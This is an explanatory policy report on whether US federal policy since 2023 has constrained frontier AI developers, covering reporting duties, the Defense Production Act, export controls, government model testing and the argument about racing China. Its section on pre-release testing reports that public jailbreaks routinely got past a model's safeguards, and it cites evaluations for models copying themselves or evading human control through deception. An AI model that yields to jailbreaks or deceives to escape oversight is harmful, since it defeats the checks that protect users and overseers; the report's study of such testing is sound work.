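# Has US Federal Policy Constrained Frontier AI Development? Safety Rules and Competition with China since 2024

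## What counts as a constraint, and what powers the federal government has

The Biden administration required the largest AI developers to report on their training runs. The Trump administration repealed that requirement in 2025 and presented AI policy as a contest with China that the US had to win by moving faster. In June 2026 an export order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI staged the release of another model at the government's request. As of November 2026, Congress had passed no general law on developing the most capable AI models. How far any of this changed what the companies did is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a constraint.

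### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and companies, further limits the term "frontier model" to those that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety".

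A legal duty needs a threshold that determines whom it applies to. The Biden administration set one at 10^26 operations in training. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it is only a rough measure of what the model can do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold in a classified test. This matches the actual worry more closely, but nobody can run the test until the model exists, and a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models rather than the models themselves, as American law already does with banks and insurers, partly because officials would struggle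 to keep any model-based trigger up to date.

### Three decisions and a test

Federal policy could affect three kinds of decisions that a developer makes: whether and when to train a model; when to release it, and to whom; and how to test it, how to secure it against theft and misuse, and what to document. A constraint on one does not necessarily constrain the others. For example, if a company delays the release of a finished model by a month, its customers have to wait, but its own engineers can keep using the model and the next training run can start on schedule.

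A government act is a constraint if it makes a developer train, release or safeguard a model differently than it otherwise would have. The act's legal form and purpose do not matter. An order that made a company remove safeguards from a model would be a constraint, and so would one that made it add them.

Some constraints slow development by delaying a training run or a release. Others shape development without delaying it, by changing who uses a model first, adding a round of tests, or tightening security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A new test causes delay only if the developer cannot run it alongside other work.

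Whether a federal action constrains a developer depends on what the developer would have done without it, and an action can constrain without being legally binding. Suppose an invented developer, Oxbow, plans to release a model on 1 June and has already tested it for six weeks and written a long safety report. A federal regulation then comes into force that requires every developer to test for two weeks and file a report, with heavy daily fines for those that don't. Oxbow adds a cover sheet to its existing report and releases on 1 June, so the regulation is binding but has not changed the testing or the release date. Now suppose there is no regulation, but on 28 May an official phones and asks Oxbow to hold the model for a month and offer it first to a few dozen banks and utilities. The official cites no law, but Oxbow agrees because it has a defence contract up for renewal and the official's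 department can impose export licences. The release slips to July and the first users are different, which is a large constraint with no legal text behind it. If Oxbow had already meant to wait until July because it was short of servers, however, the call changed only the order of customers.

Nobody can observe the release that would have happened without the rule, so the evidence is always indirect. It may be a release date that a company announced and then moved, what rivals not covered by the rule did in the same months, or whether developers returned to their earlier conduct once the rule lapsed. Any of these can mislead. For example, if developers keep up a practice after a repeal, the rule may never have mattered, or a state law or habit may have taken its place.

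The official in the example got results because of what the department might do next. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes a real case of this. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use a wartime production law against Anthropic. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that the threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour, so Hegseth did not need to win in court. An informal request is therefore about as strong as the formal powers behind it, which vary a good deal.

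### Executive orders

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and by itself it cannot oblige a private company to do anything. The June 2026 order, for example, places its duties on officials. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to build the classified test and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under that framework, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. That statement applies only to section 3, however, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used such an authority on Anthropic's models.

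Some law firms took the order seriously even though it was voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days, and warned that the framework could lay the foundation for more substantial oversight. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), saw "mandatory implications" in the order. This advice about risk does not show that any release date changed.

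### The Defense Production Act

A president can impose duties on companies by executive order when the order uses a power granted by statute. Biden's reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad authority over domestic industry for national defence. Section 705, in Title VII of the act, allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Neenan and Nicastro (2023) explain in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a guide for Congress, that a standing order delegates this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, uses it mostly to survey industries. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and no federal agency may already hold adequate data. The power allows the government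 to demand information but not to block a training run or a release, and a duty to hand over test results does not by itself require a company to run more tests.

Title I of the same act is far more coercive. It is routinely used to make suppliers fill defence orders before their other orders, which for an AI company would mean giving the government priority access to the same product that everyone else buys. Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. In principle, that language might cover computing capacity, and therefore the decision to train a model. Rozenshtein calls these broader powers largely untested, and the allocation power has been little used since the 1950s.

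How far Title I applies to an AI model depends on what the government demands. If it wants the existing model without the supplier's usage restrictions, it can argue that it is buying the same product on different terms, and the supplier can reply that the restrictions are part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language gives the government the stronger argument. Retraining the model without its safeguards looks much more like supplying a new product, and the regulations let a company reject orders for items it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. A demand to retrain would also raise the unsettled free-speech question of whether training a model is a form of expression. Since refusal can bring criminal penalties, a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order.

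Most of the act is temporary. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, extended it to 11 December. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House notice *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Congress can still renew the act retroactively if it lapses, as it did ten months after the act expired in October 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill to rewrite the act. The president now has wide discretion over the Title I priority power, and the bill would limit its use to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no companion in the Senate as of August.

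### Export controls

An export control requires a government licence before a product, software or technology goes to certain foreign places or people. BIS administers most of the controls on commercial technology. These controls can also apply inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there legally counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A control on a model can therefore apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter can take effect immediately and does not apply to rivals who haven't received one.

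A licence requirement of this kind still allows a company to offer its model to Americans, but separating them from other users is difficult. People use models through other firms' software and automated agents as well as through direct logins, and the developer may not know their nationality. When Commerce suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company switched the models off for all customers. The National Law Review (2026) called the suspension the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The power mainly affects release, the second of the three decisions, though it can also disrupt a developer's research when foreign staff lose access to the model they are working on.

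### Buying, suing and funding

The government can set conditions in its contracts on how a vendor vets its models, what the models may output and what the customer may do with them, but a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. A supply-chain designation is harsher because it marks a supplier as a security risk and can exclude its products from government systems and from other contractors' government work. The developer can then also lose customers that had no dispute with it.

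The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can investigate and sue a developer after a model is released, but it cannot approve or block the release. A frontier developer is most exposed through its own promises. If it publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them, and then ignores that framework, it may have deceived its customers. How aggressively the FTC enforces the law depends on who its commissioners are. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, recounts that in August 2026 a commission with only two members gave up "disparate impact" cases, which target practices that harm one group more than another, whatever the intent.

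Congress and the agencies can attach conditions to grants that bind only the recipient. Congress can also use funding to decide what the agencies are able to do, since a power to test models doesn't constrain developers unless it is funded. Jones Walker lists the technical staff of the government's AI testing centre, the FTC's enforcement capacity and lawsuits against state AI laws among the things that a spending bill could fund or forbid.

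### The testing centre and the NSA

That testing centre sits in the Commerce Department, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and has had three names. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promising, as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), on NIST's own page. (That order bound only agencies. TechRadar, in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, reported that Musk promised to rename his AI company to match.)

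CAISI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it said that it had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This testing may well shape how companies test and secure their models, but CAISI cannot compel them to change. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to it, and reports that it was peripheral to the decisions of June 2026. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director in November, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. A House Science Committee (2026)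 bill would give NIST an AI centre by statute, under another new name.

The NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, has the more decisive role in the June order because its director determines which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to be a classified intelligence function, whereas a civilian regulator would have had to make a public rule. Secrecy would also make any constraint harder to detect, since outsiders may not learn which models crossed the threshold or what the government then asked for.

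### What Congress can do

Only a statute could impose a general and lasting duty on all frontier developers, covering training as well as release. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need one, with the Defense Production Act and the export regulations among the more promising substitutes in the meantime. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that relying on agencies' present powers is the most effective approach, at least in the near term. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because CSET's covers AI in general. An agency that already supervises a hospital or a bank can supervise its software too, but no agency has comparable standing authority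 over the training of a frontier model.

Passing such a law is difficult. A minority of senators can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate (the filibuster), and overcoming that takes 60 of the 100 senators. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. By Jones Walker's count, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, but left them well short of 60 senators or two-thirds of each chamber. Under those conditions, Congress can hold hearings, subpoena documents and withhold money, but it is unlikely to enact an AI policy that the president opposes.

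Members of Congress therefore tend to attach contested measures that would fail alone to bills that Congress feels it must pass, such as spending bills and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year and reliably becomes law. Congressional leaders can also remove these measures, as they did in 2025 with an attempt to override state AI laws. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed the next defence bill among the business for the weeks after the election, alongside government funding, which runs out on 11 December, the same day the Defense Production Act expires.

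## October 2023 to January 2025: reporting duties and voluntary testing

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the Biden administration began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced eight of them, made by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to test their own models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses by attacking them (red-teaming), to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect model weights from theft. The commitments covered only new models more powerful than existing ones, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025),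 who later scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the White House also created no way to monitor what the companies did.

### What developers had to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it instructs federal agencies, but section 4.2 also covered developers. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control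 through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Developers had to report on three matters:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on a few specified dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself, but they did not have to run such tests.

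Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act. A separate part of section 4.2 relied on emergency economic powers to direct Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order's reporting duties applied to models and clusters above certain thresholds of computing power. In September 2024 Commerce proposed slightly different thresholds.

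| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | The same, through a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links above 100 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 Gbit/s and no single-site condition |

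The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower because a fairly small model can be dangerous if it is trained mainly on the right data. The cluster threshold covers machines that could train a reportable model within weeks. A cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about 29 days at 40% of that speed.

### Which models crossed the threshold

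Developers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. Each token requires about six operations per parameter. Roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and about four more calculate how the parameters should change.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives an estimate of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the reporting threshold. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26, so its developer would have had to report. Cutting the tokens by a fifth would have brought that model to 9.6 × 10^25 and removed the duty, though a company is unlikely to weaken its best model to avoid reporting. The formula leaves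 out training done after the main run. The 2024 proposal counted that training, so a developer near the threshold would have had to add it.

The 400-billion-parameter example is close to Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, which Meta reported took 3.8 × 10^25 training operations. Most frontier developers had stopped publishing such figures by then, so only outside estimates exist for their models. In September 2024, BIS cited the research group Epoch AI in judging that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch later estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Grok 4, released that July, were above the threshold.

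Both releases came after Trump repealed the order. But the reporting duty had covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, and xAI must have been training Grok-3 while the duty applied, because the model appeared only four weeks after the repeal. In practice, the order mainly gave the government information about unreleased models.

### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS collected the first reports through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that September would have made this one-off reporting a regular duty. Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete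 answer and seven days to clarify anything unclear. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

The reporting burden was light. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all of them. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is trivial for companies that spend enough to train such models, and it would not delay the release of a finished model.

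BIS justified the rule partly by pointing to international competition. It argued that governments and industries around the world were building AI models into their defences, and that American defence companies would have to do the same to stay competitive. The reports would help officials decide whether they needed to stimulate the development of such models and whether the models were safe and secure enough to use. The Trump administration later used the same wish to stay ahead of other countries to argue for repealing a safety rule.

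Comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election, and Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. This did not remove every legal basis for the rule, because BIS had also cited the Defense Production Act and the standing order that delegates the Act's powers. BIS's regulatory agenda still listed the proposal under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), but the listing imposed no duties.

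### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI, asked for access to the models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set a framework for the institute to get access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

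The first joint test the two institutes published was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a summary four weeks after the release, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. On most measures, the model was comparable to its rivals or modestly better. For example, it solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model.

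The results on safeguards were worse. The American institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and most worked on the version it tested. The British institute could also routinely get around the safeguards. Both noted that other developers' models had the same weakness. Anthropic released the model anyway, and NIST's summary mentions no delay or added safeguard in response.

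OpenAI's o1 followed in December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it for a limited period before its release and again shared their initial findings with the company. This time the model did better at hacking, solving 45% of the same 40 challenges at least once in ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. Experts from CISA and the NSA reviewed the transcripts. However, the institutes had tested an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public and had trouble using software tools. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so the results may understate what the model could do. The institutes warned against taking the results as a sign that any model is "safe or appropriate for release".

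The agreements led both companies to put their models through an extra round of testing by government experts, but how much this added is less clear. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists the institutes' tests alongside an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and presents both as part of the company's continuing work with outside experts. Anthropic was therefore already willing to let outsiders test its models. But the government offered expertise that a private evaluator would struggle to match, especially on classified subjects.

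Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 built on this arrangement. It made the institute the government's main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing and directed it to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, if the companies cooperated. It also directed the NSA to develop quick, classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to do similar work on nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum made American leadership in AI a national security aim and directed agencies to help protect developers' technology from foreign spies. These instructions applied to agencies, and developers could still refuse to take part.

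### No power to block a release

None of these measures allowed the government to stop a training run or a release. Officials also could not use them to make a company add a safeguard or wait for test results. Suppose that a developer had reported in 2024 that its new model gave working instructions for a biological weapon. Commerce could have asked for more information. Under the proposed rule, the company would have had 30 days to reply, and it could have released the model on the first of them. To prevent that, officials would have had to persuade the company or find another power, such as the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act. (The January 2025 diffusion rule would have required export licences for some model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it.)

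Critics nonetheless thought the order went too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called parts of it a "significant overreach of presidential statutory authority". It argued in its brief that the Defense Production Act defines national defence narrowly, and that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises rather than to regulate an industry.

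Commerce had a reasonable reply. The act's information power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and makers of military equipment, spy satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models. This supports asking who is building a model and how securely they store it. It less clearly supports asking for the results of tests on whether a model can copy itself, which BIS justified by the need to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might misuse such models. Trump repealed the order before any court ruled on the question.

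In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Compute is a poor guide to danger over time, because developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. The order partly allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. But raising them to exempt ordinary models would also have exempted some dangerous ones.

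Others wanted much more than reporting. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, welcomed the proposed rule as a "promising first step" and recommended changes. The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* had argued that government needs safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that show it what developers are building, and ways to make developers comply, possibly including licences. The order required reporting and told NIST to write guidelines, but it gave nobody the power to enforce those guidelines.

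Biden probably could not have gone much further alone, since a full licensing system would almost certainly have needed a statute. Reporting would also have helped if Congress had later wanted to write one, because officials would have known how many companies were training such models and what dangers they had found. These are reasons to value the order as preparation for regulation, but it was not yet much of a constraint.

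### How well companies kept their 2023 commitments

The best public evidence on developers' conduct in this period concerns the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They checked what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each item. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

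The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

Security of model weights had the lowest score. The paper gives it as both 17% and 23%, because Palantir scores zero in one count and full marks in the other. Most companies scored zero on this commitment. That does not prove that their security was poor, because the scoring treated silence as failure, and companies have good reasons not to tell potential thieves how they guard their weights. Companies had also not promised to publish evidence for most of the other commitments.

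Some individual items are better evidence of federal influence than the averages. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but such reports also serve as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Those agreements were a federal initiative, and they produced a specific change that the general promise had not produced at the other 14 companies.

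For the rest, the scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, at the end of 2024, and had no comparable scores from before July 2023. A company that had always red-teamed its models therefore got the same point as one that started because of its promise. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. They recommend that companies publish a report after making such commitments, for example six months later, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

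## The argument that AI is a race with China

The idea that the United States is in an AI race with China is older than the reporting requirement that Biden ordered in October 2023 and Trump repealed in January 2025. For most of its history, people did not use it to argue against safety rules.

### From Beijing's 2017 plan to DeepSeek

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for AI laws, ethical standards and safety supervision, but Americans who cited the plan mostly pointed to the 2030 target.

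A year later Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It urged the government to spend far more on AI and to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The commission also wanted more testing of AI systems before the military and other agencies relied on them.

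The tone changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 on the same day that Trump repealed Biden's order. R1 performed nearly as well as the best model OpenAI then sold, and anyone could download its weights. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the reporting threshold in the repealed order. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call for our industries", and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

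Officials and companies soon used the alarm to argue against regulation. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and warned that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

Even people who want to slow down accept part of this argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its progress but wrote that democracies could slow only as far as their lead over China allowed. Qian starts from that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, a research organisation, and thinks the fear of losing to China has become a standing argument against any regulation of the speed of AI development.

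### What the argument needs

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a government as racing if its AI policy aims mainly to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Such a government has reason to avoid rules that slow its own developers and to try to slow its rival's developers. The racing view can therefore support both repealing safety rules at home and restricting chip sales abroad.

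As a case against safety rules, the argument needs four claims:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. Safety rules shorten the American lead.
3. China would not slow down in turn.
4. The lead is small enough that the lost time matters.

The case for a decisive advantage is strongest if AI systems take over most AI research. A developer a few months ahead could then use its models to build better ones faster than its rivals could, and a small lead would grow. The American lead of the past three years is a poor test of this, because people still did most of the research. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, dismisses *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of such runaway progress, as "speculative science fiction". That dismissal is a little hasty, because the leading companies say they are working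 towards the scenario's main mechanism, the automation of AI research.

The claim is also a reason for caution, because an AI system powerful enough to settle the contest between the United States and China would do enormous damage if it went wrong, including to the country that built it. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a few months' lead in finding software flaws is worth having even if the lead never grows, but that claim justifies a much smaller sacrifice of safety.

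### A model of two racing teams

The best-known formal treatment of this trade-off is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model. In the model, each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI with no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

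Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. B can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning this way is worth almost 0.5 to B, whereas letting A win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. B therefore cuts its precautions and overtakes A.

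A avoids this by choosing 0.6. B would then have to go below 0.3 to win, but letting A win is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B has no reason to overtake. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, here 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. Either halving the lead or doubling the enmity raises the risk to 70%.

The example supports the race argument because a safety rule imposed on only one team could raise the risk of disaster. If A's government alone required a safety level of 0.8, B would win with a level of less than 0.5, and the risk would rise from 40% to just over 50%. An enforceable agreement would do much better. If both teams had to choose full safety, A would still win, and the race would be worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 without the agreement. But B could break the agreement by dropping its safety level to just under 0.7,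 so someone would have to check that both teams complied.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every precaution slows development, and that nobody can steal the leader's work. They also depend on the leader bearing its full share of the harm from any disaster. Such a leader already takes every precaution it can without losing, so a rule requiring more can only make it lose. A real company bears only a small part of the damage it might do to everyone else, so it may take fewer precautions than its lead allows. In that case, a rule could make development safer without changing who wins.

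The model also describes competition between teams, and the United States has several. By Epoch AI's measure, every AI model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from an American developer. OpenAI's closest competitors were therefore mostly other American companies, and a federal rule would bind all of them at once, much like the agreement in the example. The level of enmity between teams is a number that the modeller chooses. If talk of a race makes each government more afraid of the other's victory, then in the model the talk itself raises the risk.

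Other models reach different conclusions from different assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe development harms the careless developer rather than everyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players fear second place so much that even the prospect of an enormous shared catastrophe does not deter them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. None of these models is evidence of how Washington or Beijing actually values winning, safety or a rival's success.

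### How large the lead is

Evaluators usually measure the American lead by taking a Chinese model, finding the American model that performed about as well, and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then tested a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking.

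Two further estimates, both from Epoch AI, compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. One is a figure from May 2026, and the other is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. People often quote these estimates as measures of the gap between the US and China because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

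| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general capability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability and hacking | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
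| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average since January |
| Barry, later in 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between them. On its scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

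Some reports put the countries much closer together. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026), with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the difference at 3% on the LiveBench tests, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). These percentages compare scores, so they are a poor guide to how many months apart the countries are. DeepSeek scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic 83.4, but the last few points on a scale can be the hardest to gain.

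The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. It found that V4 Pro matched an American model that was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private software test, they scored 44% and 78%.

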